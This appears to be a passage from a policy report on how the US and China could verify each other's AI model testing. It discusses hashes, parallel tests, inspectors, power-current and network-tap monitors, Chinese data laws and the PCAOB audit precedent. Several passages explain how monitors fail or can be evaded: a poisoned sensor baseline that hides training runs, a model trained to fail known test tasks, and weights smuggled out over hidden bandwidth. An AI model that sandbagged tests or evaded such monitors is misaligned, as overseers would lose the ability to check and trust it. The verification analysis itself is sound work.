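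Delaying the release of a model's weights would hinder outside checks less than withholding them permanently. If a developer tested a model for three months before publishing it, CAISI could still run the same tests afterward and compare its results with those the developer reported. But a delay works only for models that are safe to publish. Outsiders would never get the weights of the most dangerous models, the ones they would most want evidence about.

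### Data centres and chips

A foreign government can also look for the computers in satellite pictures, which show new buildings, power connections and cooling equipment. Analysts can estimate from the cooling equipment how much electricity a site could use, but the estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If a site seems to need 100 megawatts, and each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking, the site would have about 67,000 chips, with a plausible range from 33,000 to 133,000. The pictures would not show the kind of chips or whether they were training a model or recommending videos.

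Sales records provide a second estimate, but smuggling makes it unreliable. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent computers in other countries. Remote evidence could probably expose a very large undeclared data centre, but it is a poor way to check a limit on any single model.

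### How foreign stations caught a banned gas

Foreign scientists have before detected, inside China, a serious breach of an international agreement without inspecting anything there. Manufacturers used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam, and it destroys the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to end its production worldwide by 2010. Old foam leaks the gas for decades, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly.

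In 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, after 2012. Measurements at remote stations showed that somebody was probably making the gas again, but not exactly where.

Two stations closer to China, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, could narrow down where the emissions came from. Their instruments recorded a spike of CFC-11 whenever polluted air passed over. Researchers used weather records to work out where that air had been, then calculated which pattern of emissions would best explain years of spikes. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) reported that emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017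 than in 2008–2012, with a standard deviation of 3,000 tonnes. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

The margin of error was wide, but an increase of more than two standard deviations is hard to dismiss. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, also provided evidence from the ground, reporting that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 in foam. The Chinese government began a campaign of factory inspections that year and closed illegal production sites.

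*Nature* published two follow-up studies in 2021. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues) found that the region's annual emissions had fallen by 10,000 tonnes (plus or minus 3,000) since 2014–2017, to 5,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with 7,200 in 2008–2012. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues) found that worldwide annual emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, between 2018 and 2019.

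Enforcement probably explains much of the decline, though perhaps not all of it. Park and colleagues found that emissions of two chemicals associated with CFC-11 production began to fall a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did. Some producers may therefore have stopped before the inspections started.

The stations worked because the gas drifted to South Korea and Japan whether or not China wanted it to. Training an AI model uses electricity and releases heat, but it emits nothing that crosses a border and identifies the calculation. Published weights are the closest equivalent, but a developer can choose not to release them. A cyberattack by an escaped model would leave traces in a foreign network, but only after the harm had begun.

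The CFC-11 rule was also easier to check than a limit on AI training would be. It banned new production for nearly every purpose, so a sustained rise in emissions pointed to a breach. Large data centres are legal and do mostly harmless work, so verifiers would have to distinguish one forbidden training run from hundreds of permitted ones.

Scientists took until 2019 to locate the source of CFC-11 emissions that had started to rise around 2013. They could take that long because the gas stays in the atmosphere for about fifty years. An AI developer can delete its training records in an afternoon, and many generations of models come out in six years. Closing the factories stopped further CFC-11 production, but punishing a developer would not recover a dangerous model's weights if they had already spread.

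## Giving another government access to the evidence

Foreign testers can download a published Chinese model, but they would need the Chinese government's permission to see the developer's test records or a model it has kept private. Beijing could limit them to discussing test methods, or it could let American inspectors into a Chinese data centre. This section again uses the example of the promised cyberattack test, this time of a new model from a private developer in Hangzhou.

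| Form of access | Likely Chinese participants | Main secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of test methods | TC260, CAICT | The test tasks |
| Exchange of results | CAC | What an unreleased model can do |
| Parallel tests of a common model | CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory | How skilled the testers are |
| Observed tests | CAC, CAICT, the developer | The tasks and the model's strengths |
| Inspectors or monitoring devices | CAC, MIIT, probably the security services | Model weights, customers' data, computing capacity |

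### Sharing methods and results

The exchange of best practices that Bessent expected is the least intrusive form of access. TC260's staff could explain how tests are scored under their standard, and CAICT's staff how they run them. The Americans would learn whether China had a serious method, but not whether anyone had used it on the Hangzhou model. China could also present an impressive test that its regulators never apply.

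Even this exchange would be risky if it included the test questions. CAISI has a new chemistry benchmark of 600 questions, built with the American company Scale AI. A Scale executive told FedScoop that it was essential to use questions no model had seen before and to keep them private. If CAISI gave the questions to CAICT, they might reach developers in the alliance that CAICT helps to run. Exchanging scoring rules and a few retired tasks instead would be safer.

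*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) recommends that a group including the United States and China work on process standards, such as plans for responding to incidents, and that safety thresholds be left to countries with similar values. But if the US and Chinese governments agreed on testing without a shared threshold, each could decide for itself which scores were dangerous.

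In an exchange of results, the CAC would send Washington a report on each tested model. A score alone would be easy to invent. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, the two sides shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. They also had to supply the playback equipment and format details needed to interpret it, according to the commentary to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The AI equivalent would be a complete log of every attempt the model made during testing. But a log of a successful cyberattack is close to instructions for repeating it, so the CAC would be reluctant to send one.

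The CAC could provide useful evidence without the logs. A computer can reduce any file, including a model's weights, to a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single parameter changes the hash completely, and nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash.

Suppose the CAC sends CAISI the Hangzhou model's hash and test score in March, and the developer publishes the weights in April. CAISI can then hash the published file and repeat the test. If the hashes match and the scores are close, somebody in China very probably tested the right model before its release. If the hashes match but CAISI gets a much higher score, the Chinese test was weak or the reported score was false.

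This would work only if the developer published exactly the file it had tested, since even a compressed copy would have a different hash. It would not help with a model that stays private or one that the CAC never reports.

### Testing side by side

In a parallel test, evaluators in both countries would run the same exercises on the same models. They could use one open-weight model from each country, so no company would have to hand over secrets. The test would show whether CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory could find dangerous abilities as well as CAISI could.

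Suppose American and Chinese testers each let the model make 150 attempts to break into a practice network. If the Americans record 30 successes and the Chinese record 6, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Chinese testers may have given the model worse tools or not tried very hard.

The Chinese testers could put their best people on the shared model and be careless with everything else. Choosing the model at short notice would help a little, but a good result would still show only what the testers can do when they know others will compare their work. The comparison would also reveal how good each side was at getting a model to attack a network, which both governments might consider a military secret.

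If the developer did not intend to publish its model, American officials could ask to watch the test. The CAC would have to order the developer to cooperate, and CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory would run the test. The officials could see that the test took place and how hard the testers tried. They could not see whether the developer had substituted an older model or trained the model to fail tasks it had learned about in advance.

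The observers could make cheating harder by recording the model's hash and drawing the tasks at random that morning from a sealed set. But they would still see which tasks the model completed, and Beijing might not want Washington to know that about its best hacking model.

### Inspectors and monitoring devices

If the Hangzhou company sold access to the model from its own servers, inspectors would have to check that the servers ran the tested version. They could compare hashes, read the dated logs and question engineers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that on-site inspection is possible today but takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An inspector who found the right model on the servers in June might still not know what they ran in May.

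Inspectors could monitor a building more easily than the calculations inside it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides jointly monitor data centres' entrances, as under START, and point cameras at the chips, so they could see if anyone added or removed hardware. The paper rates monitored entrances as feasible in less than two years, partly because data centres already have fences and cameras.

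*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to find out what the chips are doing. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. The researchers think the approaches that rely on people could start soonest. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress.

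The two governments would find it especially hard to agree on security features inside the chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that the features in current chips are robust, and either side might distrust the manufacturer. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia, the American chip designer, to explain alleged backdoor risks in a chip it sold to China. Chinese officials would probably be just as suspicious of an American chip that reported on its owner's work.

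An external sensor avoids some of this problem. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip. Monitoring software learned the pattern of permitted activity, such as answering requests or idling, and was then tested on training hidden within that activity. It detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

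The result is impressive, but the test used one chip and a very small model, and one false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably. At that rate, 10,000 chips would give inspectors more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

The operator could also corrupt the recording that the software uses as its baseline for normal activity. Kimpson set the alarm level with 340 five-second samples of permitted work. Adding 18 samples of training, or 90 seconds, made the software miss one kind of hidden training completely. It also raised no false alarms on permitted work, so an inspector would have had no warning that the monitor had failed.

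### A network tap, step by step

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that computes hashes of the data entering and leaving a data centre. The device would work roughly as follows at the Hangzhou company.

1. Inspectors confirm that every connection between the AI chips and the outside world passes through the device.
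2. A customer's request arrives in encrypted form. The company's equipment decrypts it and passes it to the device.
3. The device changes the request's timing and some of its technical labels, which could otherwise carry hidden messages. Both sides help generate the random values it uses, so neither can choose them.
4. The device calculates a hash of the request and sends only the hash to the American side. An optical splitter gives the company a copy of everything sent, so it can check that no other information leaves.
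5. The model's answer passes through the device in the same way. The company stores the original requests and answers.
6. Later, the American side picks some hashes at random. The company sends the matching originals to a secure computing facility, which checks that they produce the same hashes.
7. The facility runs the requests again on the declared model and compares the answers. The Americans learn whether they match but do not see the customers' text.

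Checking 3,200 random records would give about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.999^3200) of catching the company if it misreported one record in 1,000, regardless of how much traffic the data centre handles. If it misreported one record in a million, the chance would be only 0.3 percent.

For the testing promise, the records could show when a new model began answering customers and whether it was the one that was tested. The comparison would be imperfect because the same model can give slightly different answers when it runs again. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to other researchers.

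The device would also be much better at stopping someone from smuggling out a whole model than a short file. If the company found a way to hide a million bits a second in its traffic, it would need about 37 days to send 400 gigabytes of model weights, but less than a tenth of a second to send a 10-kilobyte attack program.

CAICT's engineers could help vet the device, while the CAC would probably have to order the company to install it. Neither body could easily do this at a military data centre. The device also would not help find a data centre that China had not declared, and a government that wanted to break the agreement would have good reason to use one.

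### Chinese laws on handing over evidence

Chinese law limits when a company can send these records abroad. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the competent Chinese authority. A company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and the company can lose its business licence.

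CAISI tests models and writes standards, so it may not count as a law enforcement body. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, so a cautious company would ask for approval anyway. If the records included "important data", the company would also need to pass a CAC security assessment before sending them abroad.

A cyberattack test creates a further problem because it may find flaws in real software. Rules that also date from September 2021 bar people in China from giving details of an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation other than the product's supplier. The Hangzhou company might therefore be able to share its model's score but not the log that supports it.

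The State Secrets Law covers secrets in science and technology as well as defence. The version in force since May 2024 also protects "work secrets", meaning official information that is not classified but could do harm if leaked. An official could easily decide that the results of a dangerous-capability test belonged in one of these categories.

The Counter-Espionage Law is more of a threat to individuals. Since July 2023 it has covered even unclassified documents and data "related to national security and interests". An engineer who answered an American inspector's questions frankly might be committing a crime. Interviews would be of little use unless the Chinese government first gave written permission for employees to discuss specified subjects.

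These laws restrict sharing without authorisation, which the government could grant. Article 36 refers to treaties and to the principle of "equality and reciprocity". An agreement could list the records that Chinese companies may share, such as hashes, scores and test dates, and approve their transfer in advance. If officials had to approve each transfer separately, Beijing could block any record that made China look bad.

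### How American inspectors gained access to Chinese audits

China has already let American inspectors examine sensitive company records, though only after years of refusal. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but its *FACT SHEET* (2022) says access in mainland China and Hong Kong had "always been obstructed".

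In 2020 Congress gave the board leverage. If the board found for three consecutive years that China was blocking its inspections, companies that used the affected auditors would lose the right to trade on American markets. The board made its first such finding in 2021. The SEC, the US securities regulator, explained in its *Statement of Protocol* that foreign companies have to comply with American requirements if they want to raise money on American public markets.

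On 26 August 2022 the board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The board insisted on choosing for itself which firms and audits to inspect, seeing complete working papers and keeping what it needed, and interviewing anyone involved in an audit. National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms* notes that the two sides described the agreement inconsistently and left unclear how Chinese regulators would take part. The board therefore arranged a trial run before deciding whether China had complied.

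More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn. According to the PCAOB, the team was more than twice as large as usual and stayed about three weeks longer. It examined eight audits, four by KPMG's mainland firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. The inspectors deliberately chose the kinds of audit that China had previously kept from them, including those of large state-owned companies.

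The Chinese authorities handed over all the documents on time and without redactions, and arranged the interviews and testimony the PCAOB asked for. On 15 December the board withdrew its finding of obstruction. It found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits it inspected, but said such high rates were not unexpected in a first inspection.

### What carries over to AI

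The board's three demands would also suit AI inspections. American inspectors would need to choose which models to examine, read the complete test logs, and talk to the engineers who ran the tests. They should also copy the board's practice of choosing difficult cases, because they would learn little about a state laboratory by visiting a start-up that was eager to cooperate.

Hong Kong could be useful again, because the company could bring documents, engineers and a server holding the model to a secure building there, and the inspectors would not need to enter its mainland offices. This would let them check the test of a particular model, but not find out what else was running in the company's data centre.

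The number of inspectors would probably be manageable. Thirty people working for nine weeks on eight audits comes to about 34 person-weeks per audit, and some of those people were also working on separate investigations. At that rate, auditing ten frontier models a year would take 340 person-weeks, or seven or eight full-time inspectors. But few people have the right skills, and a developer would strongly object to a nine-week delay before each launch.

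The two governments would also need to decide in advance how to treat faults found in a first inspection. If seven of eight Chinese test records had serious gaps, some politicians in Washington would call it cheating, although poor record-keeping might explain most of them.

The threat of delisting, which opened the audit records, would be less effective for AI because DeepSeek and Huawei, unlike Alibaba, have no shares listed in New York. Access to American chips is probably the closest equivalent, since Chinese developers want more of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. That would give China a reason to accept inspections, but only if Washington was willing to sell the chips rather than tighten restrictions further.

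AI inspectors would also find it harder to know what to inspect. A company listed in New York has to publish its accounts and name its auditor, so the board knew which audits existed. Nobody outside China has a list of Chinese developers' unreleased models. Even if inspectors could choose freely from the models China declared, they could miss an important one that it hadn't declared.

Nearly two years passed between the American law and the first inspections, even though accounting firms keep records in a familiar form. If AI inspections took as long to arrange, the test in the agreement might be obsolete before anyone checked a result.

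### What China would ask in return

In his November remarks, reported by The Straits Times, Bessent said he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". If American officials watched a test in Hangzhou, Chinese officials could ask to watch one in San Francisco. China might gain more from such an exchange, because its testers cannot examine the best models from leading American developers the way CAISI examines downloaded Chinese ones. Those American developers keep the weights private, and many do not offer their services in China.

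The US government would struggle to offer equal access. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that on 3 August the White House completed a framework for testing advanced models. The administration did not publish the document or the measures it would use, or say when companies would start using the framework. China could reasonably ask to read it before sharing its own methods. Because the framework is voluntary, an American company could also refuse to let Chinese observers in.

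The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September would not solve this. Lee and Hedlin note that it seems to leave most safety testing to the companies and does not require them to report problems to a regulator. They propose that an industry body or government agency choose and pay outside auditors. Such an auditor could give China better evidence than a company's own statement, although Beijing would still want to know who chose the auditor.

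CAISI is also in a weak position to act as China's counterpart. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, even less than the $15 million that Lee and Hedlin give. It also says that CAISI has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. CAISI did publish its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. This would give Chinese officials even more reason to fear that their evidence would be used for political purposes.

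The budget would pay for only limited testing. At UK AISI's estimate of $46 per attempt with GLM-5.2, 150 attempts at each of 50 exercises would cost $345,000. Testing ten such models would cost about $3.5 million, a third of the budget AP reports, before paying for staff or any work on biology.

US export rules may also require a company to get a licence before showing controlled technology to a foreign national, even at a meeting in California. The US government could grant one, as Beijing could under its own laws. Trump's opposition to "globalist" regulation suggests that Washington would be reluctant to allow foreign observers into American laboratories. An agreement could start with whatever both sides would accept at home, which for now probably means sharing methods, hashes and scores.

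### Contacts that already exist

Chinese evaluators already discuss their work with foreign institutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists two CAICT researchers among more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes and the EU AI Office also took part. Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's AI working group, sat on the steering committee. The list includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but nobody from the US government.

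All of them contributed as individuals, and the document sets research priorities, so it does not commit CAICT to testing anything. But it covers relevant subjects, including tests of cyberattack capability and ways to evaluate models that detect they are being tested. A CAICT researcher and a British one who had worked on these questions together would have less to explain to each other if their governments later agreed on a parallel test.

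CnAISDA's July meeting in Shanghai included people from the British and American delegations to the city's AI conference. Andrew Yao told them that trust would come from open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations, according to the Institute for AI International Governance. The participants also discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards, but they did not conduct joint tests.

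A parallel test would be a realistic next step. The Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses British testing software, and Singapore, which has experience bringing Chinese and American researchers together, could host the test. The Shanghai laboratory, CAICT and CAISI would run the same exercises on one Chinese and one American open-weight model. If the Chinese and American testers got widely different scores, they could compare their logs in person to find out why.
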